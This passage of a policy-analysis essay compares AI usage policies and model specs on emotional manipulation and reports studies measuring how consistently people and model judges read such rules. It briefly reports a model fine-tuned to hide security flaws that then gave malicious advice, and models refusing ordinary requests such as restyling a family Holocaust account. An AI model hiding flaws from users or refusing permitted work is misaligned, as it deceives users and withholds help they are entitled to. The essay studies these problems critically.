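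The other clause, under fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". This is very similar to the ban in the EU's AI Act. The same section also forbids exploiting people based on "age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation", which closely follows another part of the Act. Anthropic very probably borrowed the wording. Both clauses were already in its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the Act but before it became law.

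Anthropic's clause leaves out most of the conditions that narrow the EU's manipulation ban, including the requirement of significant harm. For example, a shopping assistant might falsely claim that a £12 kettle will go off sale in ten minutes. Hardly anyone would suffer significant harm by buying it, so the EU ban would not apply, though other consumer law might. Anthropic's clause would probably cover the assistant, because the false deadline is a deceptive way to rush the buyer.

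Anthropic's version also leaves unclear whether the company behind the product must intend to distort behaviour. The EU's version covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of doing so. Anthropic's phrase "to distort behavior" suggests a purpose, but it could also describe a result. The ambiguity matters when an app has learned to use guilt without anyone choosing that tactic.

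A private company can reasonably be stricter than the law, but without the EU's conditions, the undefined word "manipulative" decides far more cases.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had only two items on psychological harm. The archived versions show how the list grew.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Psychologically or emotionally harmful content | The same, as an order not to create it | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct |
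| Items | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Self-harm | Encouraging it or engaging in it | Facilitating or concealing it, including disordered eating and compulsive exercise | Promoting, facilitating or glamorising suicide or self-harm, with a separate item on eating disorders |
| Sexual violence and animal cruelty | Covered only by other sections | Depicting them | Promoting, trivialising or glorifying them |
| Products intended to cause emotional harm | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Forbidden |
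| Products that impair decision-making | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cruelty towards models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) shows the old heading still in place in spring 2026, so the change from "content" to "conduct" came with the November version. "Conduct" fits the items better, because coordinating harassment is an action, not a kind of text. The new heading also drops the word "emotionally", although one item still depends on "emotional harm". Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy whether psychological and emotional harm differ.

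The change to the sexual violence item matters more to writers. The June 2024 policy forbade generating any depiction of sexual violence, so a novelist could not use Claude for a scene about an assault, however serious the book. The 2026 wording allows the scene unless it promotes, trivialises or glorifies the violence. This rule is better for fiction but harder to apply, because raters who easily agree that a chapter contains an assault can still disagree about whether its flippant narrator trivialises it.

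Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives the company's reasons for earlier revisions. Anthropic wanted more clarity and detail, and was responding to users, new products, regulation and its own enforcement priorities. Users had complained that a blanket ban on campaign content also blocked policy research and civic education, so Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Its rules on police work had so many exceptions that people could not easily tell what was allowed.

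Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications and adds examples based partly on misuse the company had seen during the year. Anthropic also gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites from several sections into one, but it has not done the same for its rules on manipulation.

A list based on observed misuse will be most detailed about harms the company already knows how to find. Investigators can trace fake news sites through their accounts and web pages. A companion app that gradually makes its users more anxious produces millions of friendly conversations, and the company may not notice a pattern in them that would justify adding to the list.

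Anthropic also changed its enforcement wording. Until November 2026, it reserved the right to act if it learned that somebody had violated the policy. As Rijo points out, it can now act if it *suspects* a violation, though it also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. The lower standard of proof makes undefined words more of a problem for users, who may have to guess both what the rule means and how a reviewer will read their conversation.

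### Why models get more room for judgement

Anthropic's usage policy and its constitution take very different approaches. Askell and Carlsmith explain the constitution's approach by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of rules. They write that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, do not rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to talk the model into bad behaviour. But rules cannot cover every situation and can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

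Claude's constitution says firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Otherwise, Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose.

By those criteria, it makes sense for a usage policy to consist mainly of lists. Anthropic cannot train its customers or assume that they all mean well. Before building a product, a business needs to know whether Anthropic will cut off its access. An employee reviewing a suspended account needs something specific to check, because a customer told only to "be caring" could dispute almost any decision.

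Askell and Carlsmith give two reasons for the model to rely on judgement. They consider Claude highly capable, and they compare it to an experienced senior professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Experienced clinicians often disagree about psychological harm, and a patient who distrusts one can go to another, whereas a single model may make the same misjudgement in thousands of conversations on the same day, although a bad rule would have that problem too.

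Anthropic's other reason is that it believes teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour can change Claude's broader understanding of what it is. For example, suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this did not help the user. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations.

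There is some independent evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Hiding security flaws is much worse than referring someone to a therapist unnecessarily, so this result makes Anthropic's fear about the referral rule reasonable but doesn't show that the rule would have the feared effect.

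Anthropic is more specific about suicidal thoughts, and wants Claude to direct people who express them towards human support where possible. A needless referral after a bad day at work is annoying and perhaps a little insulting, but failing to refer someone who is suicidal could lead to their death. However, the absolute prohibitions in the January 2026 constitution concern matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure and child sexual abuse material, and none deals with manipulation or emotional harm as such.

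OpenAI gives a similar reason for its latest revision. As models become more capable and take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to understand human intentions and values so they can exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

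In Newsroom America's summary, minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These definitions would help a model notice that a goodnight message that makes the user feel guilty might be a problem, but they don't establish how much guilt is too much, or whether an adult who chose a clingy character is exercising agency or losing it.

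Examples are supposed to fill such gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A hypothetical example in which an AI companion tells a suicidal teenager to keep a secret would teach a model little about emotional pressure, because almost any sensible principle would forbid it. One in which the companion tells a contented adult "I'll miss you" would teach it more, since warmth and honesty favour different answers. Otherwise, Mowshowitz finds the new Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one.

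Developers also have their own interests to protect. One of the three goals in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's policy was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). This goal can favour vague wording, because a precise public promise is easier to quote in a lawsuit. It can also favour a rigid rule of always recommending a professional, which Askell and Carlsmith reject, because a company can cite the rule in its defence in court.

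OpenAI relies more on lists in its policy for teenagers. Its under-18 principles name areas where a model should take extra care, including self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised roleplay, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft and has encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. Extra care with young users also fits Anthropic's criteria, because mistakes with children can do serious harm. But a list of subjects identifies the conversations that need care without specifying how a model should talk to a fifteen-year-old who hates their body.

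### The goodnight and the guilt letter

Anthropic's two documents provide different kinds of guidance for conversations (B) and (C). Suppose the companion app in (B) runs on Claude and its developer has instructed the character to say it will be lonely.

Under the usage policy, the developer must disclose that the character is AI, in the app's interface or at the start of each session. The clause on emotional harm does not apply, because the developer's aim is to lengthen conversations, not to upset users. The clause on impaired decision-making might apply. A reviewer would have to decide whether the line is manipulative or deceptive, and whether a user's decision to chat for ten more minutes was distorted. Since the clause sets no minimum, a strict reviewer could suspend the app over a goodnight line that would almost certainly be legal in the EU. A lenient reviewer could decide that users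 know they are talking to software and are free to close it.

The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Businesses cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests. It therefore matters whether the line about Claude sitting alone all night is true. Even if Claude might have feelings, there is little reason to believe the line, because the model does no work for a conversation between messages. If the developer added the line to keep people in the app, Claude should probably say goodnight without it.

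The answer changes if the user asked for the character. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which do not include lines in a story the user has set up. Claude could therefore play the lonely friend, as long as this did not work against the user. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, but also to care about their deeper interests. These aims conflict when an adult chooses a clingy companion and loses sleep because of it, and Claude has to weigh them without a set limit on how much lost sleep is too much.

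The usage policy is surprisingly harsh on the letter in (C). Suppose the user wants to write, "You sold Mum's ring, and she still asks me where it is." The sentence is true and may help get the brother into rehab. It also shames him, and the policy forbids using Claude to "shame" individuals, with no exception for families or good intentions. A sensible reviewer would probably allow the sentence anyway, but only by adding an exception that Anthropic did not write. The clause on impaired decision-making doesn't apply, since a private letter isn't a product or service.

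The policy handles the worst version of the letter well. If the user asks Claude to claim falsely that the brother caused their mother's stroke, the request breaks the rule against misleading information about a person or event. A reviewer can see this without defining manipulation or deciding how guilty an addict ought to feel.

The constitution limits how Claude itself may persuade people but does not settle whether it may help someone else persuade. Claude has to weigh the user's aim against the brother's interests, which count even though he isn't part of the conversation. Refusing has a downside too, since the family may have few other ideas left, and Askell and Carlsmith write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Claude would probably help with the sentence about the ring and refuse to invent the stroke. It might also suggest offering to drive the brother to the clinic,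 an idea that would not come from a list of forbidden conduct.

Anthropic warns that a blocked answer does not by itself indicate a violation, and receiving an answer from Claude does not prove compliance either. If Claude writes a moving, honest and shaming letter for a user, the user has apparently broken the usage policy even though Claude was following its constitution.

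## Drafting a clause and measuring how differently it is read

Anthropic's usage policy does not define "manipulative". To help reviewers agree on what it means, a drafter could list the factors they should weigh or the acts the model must avoid. To measure how consistently people and models read a rule, researchers have begun giving many of them the same cases and counting how often their verdicts differ.

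### Three drafts

Suppose a developer wants its model spec to cover emotional manipulation. The simplest draft uses the bare term:

> Do not emotionally manipulate anyone.

This covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet. New York's list of unsafe features may not cover a companion that ends every evening by promising to reveal a secret tomorrow, but a reader can still call it manipulative. But readers have to supply their own definition. The clause permits a rater who thinks manipulation is hidden influence to allow the guilt letter in (C), while also permitting one who thinks it is pressure to forbid it.

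A second draft gives readers factors to weigh:

> When a reply could influence someone's feelings or beliefs, consider whether its purpose is hidden from them, whether the feeling or belief fits the facts, whether they are vulnerable, whether they asked for this kind of reply, and whose interests it serves. Give vulnerability the most weight.

Raters now have to look at the facts that matter, and two raters who disagree can find out which factor they disagree about. But the transcript often lacks those facts. For example, a rater reading (B) may not know why the developer made the character say it will be lonely.

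A list of factors also leaves open how to combine them. In (C), three factors favour helping with the letter: the brother will know what it is for, he really did sell his mother's ring, and rehab is in his interests. His addiction and the fact that he did not ask for the letter count against it. A rater who counts all five factors equally would allow the letter, three to two. One who counts vulnerability twice would reach a tie, and one who lets it override everything else would refuse. Giving vulnerability "the most weight" could mean either of the last two methods.

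Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They used language models to extract principles from records of people choosing between two chatbot replies. A model then applied these principles to pick a reply, either by reading the whole list at once or by applying each principle separately and taking the majority choice. The two methods picked the same reply only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a constitution together with the person or system that applies it.

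The third draft lists conduct, adds borderline examples and ends with a residual principle for everything else:

> Do not tell users that you will suffer if they leave. Do not invent or exaggerate facts to make someone feel guilty or afraid. Do not threaten to withdraw help or affection to get your way. You may give honest criticism that the user asked for, even if it hurts. You may help with a letter about something the recipient really did, but not one that blames them for an illness they didn't cause. A character in a story that the user set up may say it is lonely. Otherwise, do not use people's feelings to push them into choices they would object to if they knew how you were influencing them.

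Raters can check most of this against a transcript. The residual principle should cover the nightly cliffhanger, but it brings back some of the vagueness of the first draft. The examples can also mislead. Hart describes a boy in church who could not tell which part of his father's behaviour to copy, and a rater might similarly wonder whether the exception for painful letters also covers a painful phone script. The third draft takes the most work to write, and legal economists have studied when that work is worth doing in advance.

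### Counting disagreement

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA for comparing drafts like these. Readers see each draft alongside each case and judge whether the draft permits it. If *x* is the share of readers who say that it does, the case scores

$$d = 4x(1-x)$$

A case's score is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool will conflict, so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when readers split evenly. The draft's overall score is the average over all the cases.

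In the invented example below, ten readers judge four replies under each draft. The first number in each split is how many say the draft permits the reply.

| Reply | Bare term | Weighted factors | Listed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Blunt verdict on the novel | 9–1, score 0.36 | 9–1, score 0.36 | 10–0, score 0 |
| (B) "I'll be lonely" | 5–5, score 1.00 | 3–7, score 0.84 | 1–9, score 0.36 |
| (C) Letter about the ring | 4–6, score 0.96 | 5–5, score 1.00 | 8–2, score 0.64 |
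| (D) Presenter's messages confirmed | 7–3, score 0.84 | 2–8, score 0.64 | 9–1, score 0.36 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The scores for single cases are more useful to an editor than the average. The weighted factors produce less disagreement on average than the bare term, but readers disagree slightly more about the letter. Under the third draft, two readers still forbid the letter although an example allows it. They might think the residual principle applies, because the brother would probably object to the letter if he knew how it was meant to influence him. The drafter could fix this by stating that the examples take priority.

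In DELTA, readers actually answer two questions about each case: whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. A reader who answers no to both counts as half a vote for "permits". Dong and colleagues give the example of a classroom rule against using AI for homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but readers may hesitate to say that it's permitted.

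This means a case can score 1 even if all the readers agree. Suppose all ten think that a ban on emotional manipulation has nothing to do with delusions, and so answer no to both questions about (D). Each counts as half, *x* is 0.5 and the score is 1. Dong and colleagues separate this from ordinary disagreement by splitting the score in two:

$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

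Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is one reader's answer (0, 0.5 or 1), *x̄* is the average answer, *n* is the number of readers and *s*² is the variance of their answers. The first term measures how undecided individual readers are, and the second measures how much their answers differ. If ten readers all answer 0.5, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If five answer 0 and five answer 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

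Undecided readers probably need a sentence about when the clause applies, while firmly opposed readers may need a definition, or may disagree about values in a way that no definition will fix. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Zhang in which extra context helped with indecision and deliberation helped with firm opposition. In that experiment, using one remedy for both problems tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

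DELTA scores are meaningful only for comparing drafts on the same cases with the same kind of readers. If the developer added four harmless replies that every reader permitted, such as pancake recipes, the score for the bare term would fall from 0.79 to about 0.40, even though its wording hadn't changed. A panel of ten readers is also small, so chance can change a score considerably. If 70% of all potential readers would permit a reply, a random panel of ten has about a 15% chance of including at least nine who would. The case would then score 0.36 or less, instead of the 0.84 that a 70% split gives.

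### Real readers and simulated ones

Dong and colleagues tried DELTA on 20 invented policies about speech at universities. The vaguest included an affirmation of the university's "commitment to truth", and one of the most precise followed a US legal test for incitement. The 20 cases came from real campus controversies, such as a professor who hung a flag supporting the police on his office door. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The researchers told them to apply the policy as a referee applies the rules of a game, whatever they thought of the speech.

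Having hundreds of people read every draft would be slow, so Dong and colleagues also built simulated raters. A language model generated fictional people with a stake in the topic, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Another model wrote a short paragraph about each person's values and then answered the questions as that person. The simulated raters' ranking of the 20 policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relationship. That is good enough to flag drafts for a closer look, but a developer choosing between two similar drafts should ask people.

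The simulated panel still did much better than simpler methods. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a weak match with the human ranking. Asking it to imagine how much people with diverse viewpoints would disagree also worked poorly, as did using a dictionary that rates how concrete words are.

Concrete wording can hide disagreement. To show this, Dong and colleagues built a second set of 20 policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half used vague, rhetorical language that both simulated groups would understand in the same way. The other half listed precise-sounding criteria that depended on a term the groups understood differently. A model that rated the policies directly put them in nearly the reverse of the right order, while DELTA identified all ten policies designed for consensus. Because the researchers designed the set to defeat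 direct ratings, the result doesn't show how often such ratings would fail on ordinary policies.

A manipulation clause could easily have the same fault. "Do not exploit emotional vulnerability, as shown by dependence, distress or isolation" looks more exact than the bare term because it lists three signs. But readers who agree that the user in (B) is isolated can still disagree about whether a character that says it will be lonely is exploiting that isolation.

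The four test conversations are too few for a real test. In the university study, a ranking from half of the cases and a third of the simulated raters correlated at 0.87, on average, with the ranking from the full set, so ten cases and ten raters might be enough for a first comparison. Nobody has shown that a high DELTA score predicts disputes after a policy takes effect. The closest evidence Dong and colleagues cite is that a clarity checklist designed for prediction markets predicted fairly well which contracts would end in a dispute.

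### Whether vague wording wins support

A developer may leave "emotionally manipulate" undefined for internal political reasons. The safety team can read "Do not emotionally manipulate anyone" as banning the lonely goodnight message, the product team can read it as allowing the message, and both can approve the clause.

Dong and colleagues expected vaguer statements to win broader support, and tested this on four public consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Participants had posted short proposals and voted on each other's. In each consultation, software had sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, and the researchers scored each proposal by its approval rate in whichever group approved of it less. Vaguer proposals did not score higher in any of the four consultations. In the Austrian discussion of energy, they tended to score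 a little lower.

A British experiment gave a similar result with statements that an AI system wrote to express a group's common ground. When the statements were vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, but the share who disagreed changed little.

These results are correlations, and the vagueness scores came from simulated raters. The voters were also members of the public considering climate proposals, whereas two departments negotiating over a product may want to postpone an argument. The results give a drafter some reason to doubt that agreement requires vague wording, but inside a company it still might.

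### When the readers are models

AI models do much of the rating in practice, so a developer also needs to know whether they read a clause consistently. He and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026, gave five open models 56 rules adapted from an early Claude constitution. The models judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For each reply, the researchers measured disagreement with entropy:

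$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of judges who say that the reply complies. Entropy behaves much like the DELTA score. It is 0 if all five judges agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. The judges split most often, 94% of the time, on a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. Most of the conversations presumably had little to do with equality, and the rule's wording leaves unclear whether a reply that never mentions equality complies.

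The result for the equality rule also depended heavily on which readers He and colleagues used. The rule had the highest average entropy across the five models, at 0.81. But it was among the most stable of the 56 rules when one of those models applied it under different instructions about how to interpret it. That model probably kept giving the same answer to the recipe problem. A developer that tests a clause with a single model could therefore miss most of the disagreement.

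Stronger models have also disagreed about a longer and more detailed text, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and collected replies from twelve models. The models behaved substantially differently on more than 70,000 of the requests. Three leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged whether 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec.

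Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and kappa for all three was 0.42. The judges flagged about 40% of replies on average, so they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. In one case, the model refused to help a user turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis for friends on social media. Google's judge accepted the refusal because the spec lets a model push back when a request runs counter to the user's interests. Anthropic's judge counted it as a violation because the spec lets users transform their own material. Both passages were relevant, and the spec did not make clear which should take priority.

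The requests were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. OpenAI has also reorganised the spec since then. The method is still useful for finding weak clauses. When OpenAI's five models responded to a request in similar ways, the judges found that all five had broken the spec only 0.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% when the responses differed most. A developer could therefore look first at the requests on which its own models differ. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found principles that contradicted each other, such as assuming good intentions and refusing to give potentially dangerous information.

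A model may judge the same replies differently when it is run again. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, different models applying the same principle agreed about which reply it favoured 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time when the researchers reran it. A drafter should therefore repeat the test with the same judge before concluding that two models understand a word differently.

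Yes-or-no questions can also make judges look more certain than they are. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Every model gave one of these two answers at least 48% of the time. DELTA's second question detects some of this indecision, but the entropy test above does not.

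Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom annotators have to decide which of two replies is better. They applied 21 principles to two datasets of human choices between pairs of replies and found that the principles conflicted for 15% to 20% of the pairs. Even when every principle that applied favoured the same reply, people had chosen the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the second. These figures suggest that a list of principles can be a poor description of the judgments a model learns from. They don't show that people ignored clear instructions, because the annotators hadn't worked from these principles and the researchers used a language model to judge which reply each principle favoured.

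### Telling judges how to read

He and colleagues wrote instructions for the judges based on twelve conventions that courts often use to interpret statutes. One tells the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, another to favour the reading that best serves the purpose, and a third to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. The team tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that the judges had disagreed about most.

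| Rule (shortened) | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest with an instruction | Highest with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55, treat lists as complete | 0.79, ordinary meaning without purpose |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40, serve the purpose | 0.55, treat lists as complete |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42, make all parts compatible | 0.57, give repeated words one meaning |
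| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57, give every word an effect | 0.71, three instructions |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43, treat lists as complete | 0.67, don't stretch the rule to cases it omits |

Most instructions helped, but none was best for every rule. The instruction to treat lists as complete worked best for the human control rule and worst for the rule about assumptions. Some instructions also disrupted verdicts the judges had previously agreed on. After He and colleagues subtracted that effect, only one of the twelve instructions improved consistency for the rule about humanity's benefit.

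In the third draft of the manipulation clause, an instruction to treat the list as complete would permit the nightly cliffhanger and leave few cases for the residual principle. An instruction to serve the clause's purpose would probably forbid the cliffhanger. Either instruction might make judges more consistent, so the developer has to decide which result it wants. Omitting the instruction also affects the result, because all five models tended to read rules broadly by default, though this varied by rule. A broad reading of the bare term "manipulation" could easily make a model refuse to help with an honest letter.

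### Letting a model rewrite the rule

He and colleagues also automated the redrafting. A small language model proposed new versions of a rule, and a larger one judged replies under each version twelve times, once with each interpretive instruction. In the simpler method, the program kept whichever version produced the least disagreement and repeated this until further improvement was negligible. In the other method, the researchers trained the small model with a reward for consistent verdicts and a penalty for straying too far from the original text.

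On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, the best version of each of the five rules tested had an average entropy below 0.1, down from between 0.27 and 0.41 for the originals. For example, rewriting "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

That improvement is less reassuring than its size suggests, because entropy is equally low whether the judges all accept a reply or all reject it. Read literally, the new rule could forbid the pancake recipe, because the recipe does nothing to reduce global risks. If the recipe were rejected in all twelve readings, the score would still be perfect.

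Another revision replaced a requirement that replies "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty with a ban on promoting or condoning them. Nearly any reply to an ordinary question satisfies the ban, which may explain much of the drop in entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. But a model might now comply even if it calmly changed the subject when a user described tormenting a flatmate. Most of the seven people who checked the revision thought it mostly preserved the meaning.

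They objected strongly to some other revisions. The simpler method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Six of the seven thought this had significantly changed the meaning, and the other was unsure. The program could not detect this because it chose between versions only by how consistently the judge applied them. He and colleagues recommend that people review the final text.

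### Consistent and wrong

A human drafter can make the same mistake. The clause "Refuse anything sad" would score very well, but it would stop a model from helping a widow write a eulogy or a family write a letter to an addicted brother.

The three manipulation drafts have a milder form of this problem, because they only forbid things. A model that refused to help in any of the four conversations would comply with all three drafts. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. OpenAI's models all declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some offered other ways to stay safe and others just refused. The judges passed every reply. A developer that wants the frightened family to get help also needs a clause about helpfulness, and should include unnecessary refusals among the test cases.

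Another precaution is to write down the intended verdicts before anyone reads the drafts. Suppose the developer wants to permit the blunt criticism and the honest letter, and to forbid the lonely goodnight and the confirmation of the delusion. In the invented example, 21 of the 40 verdicts match these intentions under the bare term, 29 under the weighted factors and 28 under the listed conduct. The listed conduct has less than half the disagreement score of the weighted factors but matches one fewer intended verdict, because nine of its ten readers agree that the model may tell a sleepless, delusional user that the television presenter is sending them messages.

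That may not matter if another clause covers delusions. The raters in the university study had to assume that each policy was the only one in effect, whereas a model spec has many clauses. If no other clause covers delusions, the developer can add "Do not confirm a delusion" to the list. Suppose nine of the ten readers then forbid the reply. The number of matching verdicts rises from 28 to 36, but the disagreement score stays at 0.34, because the formula gives the same result whether nine readers permit a reply or nine forbid it.

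The developer would then need new conversations for the next test. The third draft's examples include honest criticism and painful letters because its author had already seen (A) and (C). Good results on those two are therefore weak evidence of how raters would handle a phone script, a breakup message or an AI companion that promises to reveal a secret tomorrow.

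## Labels, classifier thresholds and refusals

Raters often disagree about whether a reply is safe, but developers usually train a classifier on only the majority's label.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 123 people judge a reply to the sleepless user in (D), in which the chatbot changes the subject instead of discussing the television presenter. The reply is labelled "safe" whether 60 of them call it unsafe or only three do, so the classifier cannot learn from the label that nearly half of the raters objected when 60 do.

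The number of raters comes from a real dataset, DICES, in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used it to study why raters disagree. Because asking people for their reasons is expensive and their answers are often unreliable, they had a language model mark features of each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". They then looked for simple combinations of features that predicted each rater's labels, and compared these with combinations that predicted safety experts' labels.

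Some raters misread the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked harmless replies as unsafe when the user had written something harmful. Others understood the task but read the policy differently. They objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful message without refusing or correcting it, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

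All of these raters might vote "unsafe" on (D) for different reasons. One might be reacting to the user's alarming message, another to the change of subject, and another to a question about what the presenter's messages said. The first rater judged the wrong text, and better instructions would help. The other two have found gaps in the policy that its writers need to fill, which a vote count won't show.

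Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then brought up Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups objected to some replies that the overall majority had accepted. These are group averages, and the researchers warn against using them to predict an individual's opinion.

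One alternative to a majority vote is to keep the distribution of labels. The classifier would then learn a value of 0.49 when 60 of the 123 raters object and 0.02 when three do. This takes little extra work and preserves near-ties, but it also preserves the votes of people who misread the task.

Another approach is to model groups of raters separately. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a classifier flags whatever any group considers harmful. But because these rules can only count against a reply, a group that finds the majority too strict would gain nothing, and each group the developer added would lead the classifier to flag more conversations.

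### Sending disputes to an expert

A developer can also ask an expert to settle disputed cases. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used this method to study how chatbots treat disabled people. Four annotators with experience of disability helped label 525 replies by three models, with two annotators per reply. Their average agreement (kappa) on whether a reply was harmful was 0.31, and it was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters).

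The same rubric produced much better agreement about physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues conclude that the lower agreement about pity and erasure reflects real disagreement among disabled people rather than vague guidelines. That is plausible, but the rubric could still be less clear about pity than about physical harm. The two figures also come from only about 30 replies each.

A fifth rater decided the 143 replies on which the annotators disagreed, and called 57 of them harmful. The annotators had agreed that about 67 others were harmful, so one person was responsible for 46% of the final "harmful" labels. The fifth rater was an expert in finding failures in AI models but had no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The choice of expert can therefore change what a classifier learns about pity.

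Clinicians have often disagreed when rating chatbots, so psychiatrists may not be a safer choice for (D). In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists received a detailed rubric and 90 minutes of training, then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales. A single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and below 0.40 is usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than over replies about ADHD.

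Interviews helped explain the differences. One psychiatrist gave high marks for respecting boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. A colleague was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. Where the colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist almost always gave a 2. Averaging the two gives a 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve such disagreements.

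Raw agreement rates can understate disagreement over labels. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model judging whether a counsellor's behaviour was harmful agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Sending only disputed cases to experts also misses any mistakes that all the raters share. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models which rules a simple program could check and which needed judgment. When all four called a rule from regulatory texts checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On the operating rules of a credit agent, they tended to make the same mistakes, and their unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time. Similarly, if none of the raters has ever been pitied, they may all judge a pitying reply harmless, and no expert will see it.

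### Where to put the threshold

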